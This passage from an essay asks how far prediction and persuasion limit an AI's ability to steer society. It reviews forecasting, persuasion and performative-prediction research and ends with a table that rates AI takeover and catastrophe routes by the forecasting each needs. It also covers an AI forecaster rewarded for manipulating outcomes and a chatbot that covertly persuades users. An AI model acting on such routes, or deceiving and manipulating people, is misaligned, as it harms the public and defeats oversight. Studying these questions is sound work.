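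Most mixtures incubated for about 20 hours. If all the plates in a round had incubated together, the six rounds would have needed five days of incubation, about 3% of the six months the project took. The last three rounds took only two months. More machines and better organisation could therefore have made the project much faster.

People still did much of the work. They wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and fixed a dispensing problem that had made identical mixtures give different results. After the third round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract, gave GPT-5 internet access and supplied a paper describing the best published recipe. Results improved sharply in the next round, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-5's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work needed experienced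 operators and that the result may not carry over to other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six were made in large enough amounts to see with a standard method.

Other systems have completed rounds faster. CABBI (2025), an American bioenergy research centre, describes one that completed four rounds in four weeks. It increased the activity of one enzyme 16-fold and another 26-fold, using fewer than 500 variants of each. Hebenstreit and colleagues mention another protein project that took six months, including shipping delays. The researchers who ran it thought continuous operation could cut this to one or two weeks.

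The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials, works about 100 times faster than a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). When a rack jams or a sample spills, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. Checking the results has been harder to automate. In 2023 the laboratory reported dozens of new materials, but its paper later needed a correction because outside researchers had questioned whether the materials were new.

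People also limit what these systems may do. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent choose chemical measurements, interpret the data and flag failed experiments, but only within limits that people had set. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that an AI laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with minimal human intervention.

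Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed answer immediately and at almost no cost. Enzyme experiments come closer to this than most biology, since a round can take a week or less. But a laboratory mouse lives for two to three years, so a laboratory running mouse lifespan studies back to back would complete only about four in a decade.

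## How predictable are lives, cultural success and politics?

Nobody can rerun a childhood or an election the way a biologist can repeat an experiment with another dish of the same cells. Social scientists therefore test predictions mostly by withholding outcomes they have already recorded, or by asking forecasters about events that have not happened yet.

### 160 teams and 4,242 families

The best-known test with withheld outcomes is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a study of 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the parents several times, visited the homes, tested the children and questioned their teachers. By the time the children were nine, the study had 12,942 variables for each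 family.

The organisers gave 160 teams these data, together with six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, and asked them to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

The organisers scored each set of predictions by

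*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average).

A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the score uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only 11% smaller than it would have been from guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means it was 2.5% smaller.

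The organisers also tried a simple statistical model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The best teams, many of which used elaborate machine learning, did only slightly better than this model, and many teams did worse. The teams' methods varied a great deal, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the true outcomes. They also tended to fail on the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes.

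### What would more data change?

Some of the same researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They mainly chose families of children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) divide prediction error into two parts. *Irreducible error* is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. *Learning error* comes from wrongly estimating the average outcome for such people.

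Suppose two children have given identical answers to every question, and one later averages 2.0 at school and the other 4.0. Any model must give them the same prediction. The best prediction is 3.0, which has a squared error of 1 for each child. A model that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 1.25. A better algorithm can remove only the 0.25 that is learning error, because the other 1 is irreducible.

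The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. A boy called Charles (all names are pseudonyms) attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term whose grades were being predicted, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, against a predicted 3.15, and it recovered after his mother found out. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because a neighbour and her grandparents helped raise her, which the survey had not covered. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. That answer did not convey that they fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out.

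Adding more families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. Adding more questions would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because a model would have more to learn from the same number of families. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000, a model that allowed every pair to interact would have 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had grades for only 2,121 children.

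Lundberg and colleagues do not estimate how large each part of the error was. The teams' predictions were similar, which suggests that better algorithms would not have predicted much more accurately from these data. This is not proof, since all the teams learned from the same few thousand cases.

It is also misleading to call error "irreducible" when better data might remove it. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, reply that predictability always depends on the information available, and that nobody can know whether a forecaster has reached the limit. They treat true randomness, which no data would remove, as a separate category, but say it cannot be measured. They add that predictability depends on the question too. It is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and easier to predict whether someone will have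 a child than when.

Larger datasets do allow better predictions of some outcomes. In 2024 Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues trained a model on official records of the jobs, incomes and health of millions of Danes. In a test group aged 35 to 65, half of whom died within four years, the model correctly predicted whether a person would survive that period in 78% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But death within four years is a nearer and better-recorded outcome than a teenager's grades six years later, so this result does not show that the same records would have helped predict Charles's grades.

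### The same 48 songs, eight times over

Researchers have tested how predictable cultural success is by repeating the same competition with separate groups of people. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website in the 2000s where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used their choices to measure each song's quality, meaning how much this audience liked it when nobody influenced anybody else. The site assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

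All eight worlds began with the same songs, no downloads and the same kinds of people, but they produced different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times* that the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th for quality, came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads.

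Social influence also made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs by number of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid.

An urn with one red and one blue ball shows how luck can have such lasting effects. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls always settles down, but before the first draw, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so even knowing the rules perfectly does not help predict it. After 100 draws, one can predict the final share to within about ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Similarly, a record company that cannot pick hits in advance can wait a week and promote the songs that are already ahead.

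Salganik, Dodds and Watts conclude that knowing more about the songs or the audience could not remove this kind of unpredictability. This is true of general knowledge about the audience. But the worlds differed in who visited and in what order, so someone who knew every visitor's tastes and arrival time could presumably have predicted more. No record company has such information, and influence is probably stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews, than it was on the website.

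An outcome that is hard to predict may still be easy to influence. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real, though the best songs eventually recovered. Someone who controlled the counts could therefore have promoted a mediocre song without being able to forecast any listener's choice.

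### Averages are easier than individuals

Individual choices may be hard to predict, perhaps partly because of chaos in the brain, but the random differences between them can largely cancel out in a crowd. If each of 10,000 voters has a 55% chance of supporting a candidate and they decide independently, nobody can say with confidence how any one of them will vote, but the candidate will almost certainly get between 54 and 56%. The same averaging makes the pressure of a gas predictable.

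Averaging works only if the individual deviations are independent, and in the song experiment they were not. Errors in opinion polls are not independent either. Polls in the same race often miss in the same direction, for example because the same sort of voter does not answer. In 2018 Houshmand Shirani-Mehr, Andrew Gelman and colleagues compared over 4,000 American polls with the election results and found a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the pollsters' stated margins implied.

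Herding may sometimes make events easier to forecast. Sornette and Osorio propose that some extreme events, including the largest financial losses, arise from feedback that builds up for a time and then stops. These events, which they call dragon-kings, could have warning signs that ordinary fluctuations lack. But a sign that a market has become unstable doesn't necessarily show when it will crash.

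Language models have made it possible to test predictions of both averages and individuals on a large scale. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Robb Willer and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 survey experiments on Americans, most of which tested whether reading some text changed people's answers. They asked it how different groups would respond, and used its answers to predict 476 effects. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.85, and it was no lower for studies that had not been published when the model was trained. However, the predicted effects tended to be too large. As with the models of cells, a model that ranks effects well can have a high correlation even if it gets their sizes wrong.

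Predictions for individuals are less accurate. Joon Sung Park, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions on each person's behalf. Its answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. That figure is a rough ceiling on the model's accuracy, which researchers rarely have, and the model was not very far below it.

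That result may depend on the questions, which were mostly about stable attitudes and circumstances. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested similar "digital twins" in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers correlated with those of the real people at only about 0.2, and they varied less than people's answers do. Detailed personal data helped to show how people differed from one another but did not substantially improve predictions of the overall averages. All these studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better.

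### AI forecasters in 2026

Forecasting contests test predictions of future events, many of them political or economic. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and had never been won by an AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published during the contest, de Neufville (2026) retracts his claim from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system had come third in the spring. He thinks the machines' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board.

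Entrants in the Cup rank higher partly by answering more questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot in the summer 2025 contest came 37th of 551 entrants, but also 37th of the 51 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

A better comparison gives people and bots the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters beat bots by an average of 20 points per question, which on Metaculus's logarithmic scale means roughly that they gave 22% more probability to what happened. Their lead had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals then beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points.

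The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93% of the time. The same figures imply a margin of error of about six points, so either team could be somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals also individually outscored every bot.

Another comparison, ForecastBench, includes *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported another probable tie. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that an AI that tracks market prices will overreact whenever the market does. It adds that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits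 that the sample is small.

Its point about markets has some support. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows forecasters the current price. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse on these questions than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably did better.

### Why a tie does not reveal the ceiling

Two forecasters can tie at any level of skill. Suppose half the questions in a contest have a 90% chance of a "yes" and half have a 10% chance, but neither forecaster has the information to tell which are which. Both answer 50% every time and tie with an average squared error of 0.25, whereas someone with that information would score 0.09.

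Both forecasters in this example are *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as their probabilities imply, so calibration does not reveal the ceiling on predictability either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The probabilities were generally well calibrated but had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. Good calibration helps anyone who has to act on the forecasts, but much sharper forecasts might still be possible.

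Two forecasters who are equally accurate but disagree can't be at the ceiling on accuracy, because averaging their forecasts would reduce the error. When they give an event probabilities *p* and *q*, the squared error of their average is lower than the average of their squared errors by exactly (*p* − *q*)²/4, whether or not the event happens. If bots and professionals tied but always differed by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts would reduce the error by 0.01. Close agreement wouldn't show that they had reached the ceiling, because both might lack the same information, as the 160 teams probably did.

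The bots also have faults that their makers can probably fix. De Neufville mentions that they cannot open some web pages that people can read, and that they are sometimes overconfident. This suggests that the bots could still improve, though it does not show by how much.

The contests also cover short periods. The questions in *FutureEval Spring Results* all resolved between January and May 2026. Typical ones were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. To look for a limit on prediction, researchers would need to pose similar questions one month, one year, five years and ten years ahead, compare the answers with simple historical frequencies, and repeat the test with better models and more information. If each improvement let forecasters make useful predictions further ahead, they would not yet have reached the limit. If one-month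 forecasts kept improving while five-year forecasts did not, that would look more like the limit that Selz and Craig found in simulated weather.

Such a study would take years, since a ten-year forecast made today can't be checked until 2036. Testing models on past events is quicker, but their training data may already include the outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected some of the few long-range data on human forecasters. In his early research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. In a later study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, which looked up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. How far ahead politics can be predicted may therefore depend on the question.

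### How close are people to the limit?

Some writers have argued that intelligence beyond a certain point would bring little benefit because the world is so unpredictable. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that growing errors limit forecasts of societies as well as of the weather, but he points out that this does not imply that people are close to those limits.

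Sotala uses a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed professions whose experts perform well, such as weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants, and others whose experts perform badly, such as stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right. If the experts who perform badly do so because they lack feedback, an AI could improve on them by practising on thousands of past cases. But share prices and criminal careers may also be harder to predict than the next day's weather, so the list is not enough to show that feedback explains the difference.

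The Fragile Families Challenge helps a little to distinguish the two explanations. The teams' algorithms had immediate feedback on thousands of cases and still barely outperformed a model with four variables, so practice and better methods were not enough with those data. In the song experiment, even the most skilled forecaster could not have picked the winning song in a particular world before the first visitor arrived without knowing who would visit.

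Sotala's argument still seems correct, but how far it is possible to improve on human forecasts probably varies by question. On political and economic questions a few months ahead, the bots made up a gap of about 20 points in a year, and there is no obvious reason for them to stop at the level of the best human forecasters. But they have not yet clearly passed that level, and the market prices on ForecastBench show how hard it is to improve on what others already know.

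When predicting individual lives, a more capable agent would gain more from new data than from analysing the old data better. An AI with access to Charles's computer could have noticed the video games in the first week, well before his mother did, but it could not have found them in a survey from six years earlier.

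## Can people be steered when they react and resist?

People, unlike storms, may act differently when they hear a forecast or learn of a plan that concerns them. If a navigation app shows that a road is clear, enough drivers may switch to it to cause a jam. If a newspaper reports that a sound bank is about to fail, customers may withdraw their savings and make it fail. Anyone who wants to predict or steer a society therefore has to allow for the effects of their own words and actions.

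### A rule that stops working when a government uses it

Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained why a model that forecasts well can still be a poor guide to choosing policy. Economists estimated the constants in their models from past data, then compared policies by changing the policy in the equations and keeping the constants fixed. But the constants summarise decisions by firms and households, who act partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes the constants too.

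Lucas wrote mainly in response to the belief that a government could buy lower unemployment with permanently higher inflation. Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. When prices rise faster than that, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, so they hire more people. The data then fit the rule

unemployment = 6 − ½ × (inflation − 2), in per cent.

A government that trusts this rule might aim for 6% inflation and expect 4% unemployment. It may get that for a year or two. Then workers come to expect 6% inflation and demand pay rises to match. Labour is no longer cheap, so unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays high. The true rule has *expected* inflation in place of the 2. Nobody could have seen this in the old data, because expected inflation had always been 2%.

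American inflation rose from under 2% in 1965 to about 9% in 1975, and unemployment rose from 4.5% to 8.5%. Oil prices had also jumped, so economists still disagree about how much changed expectations contributed to these increases.

Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept adjusting the constants to correct for their latest errors, which let them follow changes in behaviour as they happened. Their short-term success is therefore no evidence that a model can compare policies nobody has tried.

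His argument is compatible with models that include people's reactions to policy. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* presents a way to simulate policies in existing models while letting expectations respond. It assumes that people form their expectations rationally, but real people seem to adjust more slowly. When the Federal Reserve brought inflation down from 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983, unemployment reached 10.8%. It would probably have stayed much lower if everyone had believed from the start that inflation would fall. A more capable agent might model expectations better than economists do, but it would have to learn from past policy changes how people form them, and there have been few such changes.

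### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are impossible, because any forecast with enough authority changes the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the debate that followed in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections the same year, replied that a forecaster can account for people's reaction to the forecast.

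Suppose candidate A would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A forecast that A is ahead makes some supporters stay at home, and A loses a quarter of a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50. If the published forecast is *p*, the result is

*v*(*p*) = 60 − ¼(*p* − 50).

If the forecast is 60%, A gets 57.5%, so the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is 58%, A loses two points and gets exactly 58%. A forecast that comes true once people have reacted to it is called a *fixed point*. If voters instead liked to back the winner, and A gained a quarter of a point wherever the example has A losing a quarter of a point, the fixed point would be about 63.3%.

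Simon's proof that a fixed point exists does not depend on these numbers. A forecast of 0% cannot be above the result it produces, and a forecast of 100% cannot be below it. If the result changes smoothly with the forecast, the two must be equal for at least one forecast.

If the result does not change smoothly with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose A's supporters all become complacent at once, so that A gets 60% if the forecast is 55% or lower and 52% if it is higher. Then no forecast comes true. Such a sudden change is unlikely in a large electorate, since different voters would become complacent at different forecasts. Critics of the proof have also objected that votes come in whole numbers, so the result cannot change perfectly smoothly, but with millions of voters the jumps are tiny.

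The proof also shows only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know how voters will react to a forecast, and researchers disagree about how strong that reaction is. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, link shifts towards the leading party to mental shortcuts and shifts towards the trailing party to a sense of fairness, so the direction of the reaction may also vary between elections. The example assumes that voters pay attention to a single forecaster and don't try to outguess the forecaster's correction for their reaction.

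Trial and error can replace some of this knowledge. If the forecaster publishes 60%, support falls to 57.5%. If the forecaster then publishes 57.5%, support moves to about 58.1%. Publishing that figure moves support to just under 58%, and further repetitions bring it closer to the fixed point of 58%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the general cycle in which someone fits a model, people respond to it, and the data change. The forecasts converge here because voters react weakly. If each extra point in the forecast moved the vote by more than a point the other way, successive forecasts would swing further from 58%.

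Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may choose at random between forecasts can always be right on average, even when people react abruptly, and can efficiently learn how to do so. With the complacent supporters, the forecaster could publish 55% in three elections out of eight and slightly more in the other five. The result would then average 55%, in line with the average forecast. But every forecast would miss by three or five points, so being right on average may be of little use.

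Forecasts can also fail because they give people new information. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model economy in which people trade under uncertainty. Even if the economy was otherwise well behaved, a correct public forecast might not exist unless the forecaster used only a very narrow class of data.

### When a forecaster gains by moving people

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues coined the term *performative prediction* for forecasting that changes what it predicts. They called a forecaster *performatively stable* if, after people have reacted to it, no other forecasts would fit the resulting data better. They called it *performatively optimal* if no other forecaster would have a smaller error after people had reacted to that other forecaster instead. The difference matters because a forecaster can reduce its error by making people more predictable.

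Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes the probability *p* that a bank will collapse this month, and depositors' reactions make the true probability 0.05 + 0.9*p*. The only forecast that matches the true probability is 0.5, and its average squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead announces that collapse is certain, the bank collapses 95% of the time, and if the forecaster announces that it is impossible, the bank survives 95% of the time, so the error is only 0.05 in either case. A forecaster rewarded only for low error would therefore push the bank towards ruin or safety and have no reason to prefer either. The forecast of 0.5 has the largest error of any in this example, and Perdomo proves that this can happen even to forecasts that pass very strict tests of calibration.

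A reader of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes this as two pressures on an AI that answers questions, one to be accurate and the other to make the outcome more predictable. Standard scoring rules can then favour a dishonest answer, but only if the forecaster has a lot of influence over the outcome. If the depositors reacted less, so that the true probability was 0.3 + 0.4*p*, the honest forecast of 0.5 would have the smallest error, 0.25 compared with 0.3 at either extreme.

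### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Hayek argued against central planning partly by observing that economic knowledge is scattered among individuals. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of firms use less of it, though most of them never learn why the price rose. A planner without prices would have to find out what each firm could use instead. Hayek later added that competition creates some of this knowledge, because nobody knows how cheaply a firm can make something, or whether customers will want it, until someone has tried.

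One reply is that computers can do the planner's work. In 1967 the Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in under a second. AI strengthens this reply because it could also collect much of the scattered knowledge, by analysing purchases, reading factory sensors or asking millions of people what they need. Large retailers already use computer forecasts to help restock thousands of shops.

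People who know that a planner will act on their answers have a reason to distort them. Soviet factory managers understated what they could produce because high output one year led to a higher target the next. Better monitoring would catch some of this, but it could not reveal a better way of working that nobody had tried. An AI could try new methods itself, but only as fast as customers and suppliers respond.

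Hayek's argument also concerns running a whole economy well. An agent with a narrower aim, such as getting rich or causing a shortage, can use market prices like anyone else and doesn't need to gather most of the knowledge dispersed across the economy.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because new knowledge strongly affects history and we cannot know today what we will only discover tomorrow. This is convincing about a forecaster's own discoveries, but a more knowledgeable agent could still predict what others will find out, as a teacher often can with a pupil. A superintelligence could be surprised by its own later ideas, and by those of equally capable rivals, without being surprised by ours. Popper's argument is also about the content of discoveries, and some of their effects can be predicted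 without knowing that content. For example, analysts could say years ahead that solar panels would keep getting cheaper.

Popper still thought governments could steer societies. He recommended what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which a government makes a small reform, watches the result and corrects its mistakes. This method relies on feedback and doesn't require a theory of history.

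### How well can AI change people's minds?

The most direct way to steer people is to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI does this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

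Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. The winners of an earlier persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, professional canvassers moved opinion by 5.9 points less than the AI did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

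The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that in an earlier study of more than 42,000 people, tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Current systems evidently don't need a detailed model of someone's mind to persuade them, so chaos in the brain gives little protection.

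The effects fade, however. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an amount too small to detect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Someone who wanted to keep people's opinions changed would have to keep persuading the same people.

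Persuasion can also change what people do. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

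### Getting people to listen

In all these experiments, people had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people have not agreed to one. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

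Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert effect was probably smaller because people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy, which gave it few chances to argue. The effect could be larger on subjects people raise every day, such as their health or marriage. Even an average shift of one point can matter, since Donald Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than one point each in 2016, but changing someone's opinion on one policy is much less than changing their vote.

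Political campaigns have run into the same difficulty. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that language models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found little sign of this in the American midterm elections. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied. If each person who replied had shifted by 13 points, as in the experiments, the average shift among everyone contacted would have been about 0.2 points. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising and still underperformed the polls. This is weaker evidence, because advertisements are not conversations and many other things affect an election.

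Simon also thinks getting people's attention is the hard part. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, language models cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would help a campaign, but it would not let anyone choose election results.

People resist a chatbot more when they know it is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used 60 British policy questions on which AI had been especially persuasive, and found that telling people about the chatbot's persuasive intent made it less effective. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also helps people resist. But Hackenburg and colleagues point to evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less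 persuasive. A persuader that can hide its purpose, or that people already trust, would therefore meet less resistance.

### Would markets and societies hold a superintelligence back?

Reason's reviewer argues that an AI trying to steer civilisation would face systems that also predict and steer. Markets anticipate shortages and move resources, societies coordinate, and ecosystems adapt. The reviewer thinks these responses would make the AI face a game with many players and "radical uncertainty", rather than a problem it could solve alone.

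The description is fair, and the experiments on persuasion support part of it, since people ignore messages and become wary of persuaders. But people can respond and still lose to a stronger opponent. A chess player responds to every move, and a much stronger player still wins nearly every time. Markets don't reliably stop a firm from becoming a monopoly, and societies have often failed to stop a small group from seizing power. How much other people's responses would constrain an AI depends on its resources, whether its opponents noticed what it was doing, and whether they could act together.

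The reviewer also uses Google Maps as an example of prediction without control, since it predicts commuting times but cannot clear traffic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use traffic forecasts to make nearly the opposite point, that a forecast can turn out wrong because drivers change routes in response to it. A service that millions of drivers follow has some control over traffic, whether or not anyone intends to use that control.

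### Incentives, force and simpler institutions

Rulers have usually steered people without predicting each person's reactions. A tax or subsidy changes what a choice costs and leaves individuals to decide how to respond. When Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the city centre in 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. The city did not need to know which drivers would take the bus, and it could adjust the charge if traffic fell too much or too little.

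Incentives go wrong when people find an easier way to earn the reward than doing what it was meant to encourage. In 1902 the French rulers of Hanoi paid residents for every rat's tail they handed in. Officials soon saw live rats without tails, because people were cutting off the tails and letting the animals go to breed. A cleverer designer might have foreseen this trick, but residents would still have had a strong motive to look for others.

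Controlling people by force requires even less knowledge of what they want, because force removes options. About three million people left East Germany before the government closed the border in Berlin in 1961. Only about 5,000 escaped across the Berlin Wall in the next 28 years. The guards did not have to predict who would try, but the state needed many guards who would obey. The guards opened the crossings in November 1989 when crowds reached them.

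A ruler can also change institutions to make people's behaviour easier to see and direct, much as Scott's foresters planted trees in rows. Since 1943 American employers have deducted income tax from wages and reported it to the government. The tax authority estimates that people fail to report about 1% of such income, compared with 55% of income that nobody else reports, such as cash paid to a self-employed builder. Changing the default option can also direct behaviour. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that when an American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, participation rose from 49% to 86%, although anyone could still opt out.

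All these methods have coarse goals, such as less traffic or more tax paid, and work without predicting the details of people's lives. They also depend on powers that intelligence alone would not give an AI. It would first have to gain control of a government, a large employer or a widely used platform, or persuade the people who run one to act for it.

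## Which catastrophe scenarios need precise prediction?

An AI that wanted to harm people would face the same limits as one that wanted to cure them, but how much these would hinder it depends on its plan. Some plans work only if a long chain of untested steps goes exactly as calculated, while others allow it to retry after failures. The table compares threat models by how far ahead the attacker must forecast, how precisely it must measure, how many physical trials it needs and how much failure it can tolerate. Nobody has measured these requirements, so the entries are rough judgements.

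| Threat model | Length of forecast | Detail of measurement | Physical trials | Tolerance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology designed without trials | Short in time, but covers every step of assembly | Single atoms | None, by assumption | Almost none |
| Engineered disease | Weeks or months, for a coarse aim | Fine for the design, coarse for the spread | Many for a new design | Low |
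| Exact control of a chosen person | Months or years | Very fine and constantly renewed | None, but each attempt is a test on the target | Low |
| Winning over anyone among many | Minutes to weeks | Coarse | None | High until someone raises the alarm |
| Attacks on software | Seconds to days | Exact, but often easy to obtain | Few or none | High until someone notices |
| Gradual gain of money, allies and infrastructure | Months, renewed at each step | Coarse | Few at first, many to replace human workers | High for most steps |

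### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario

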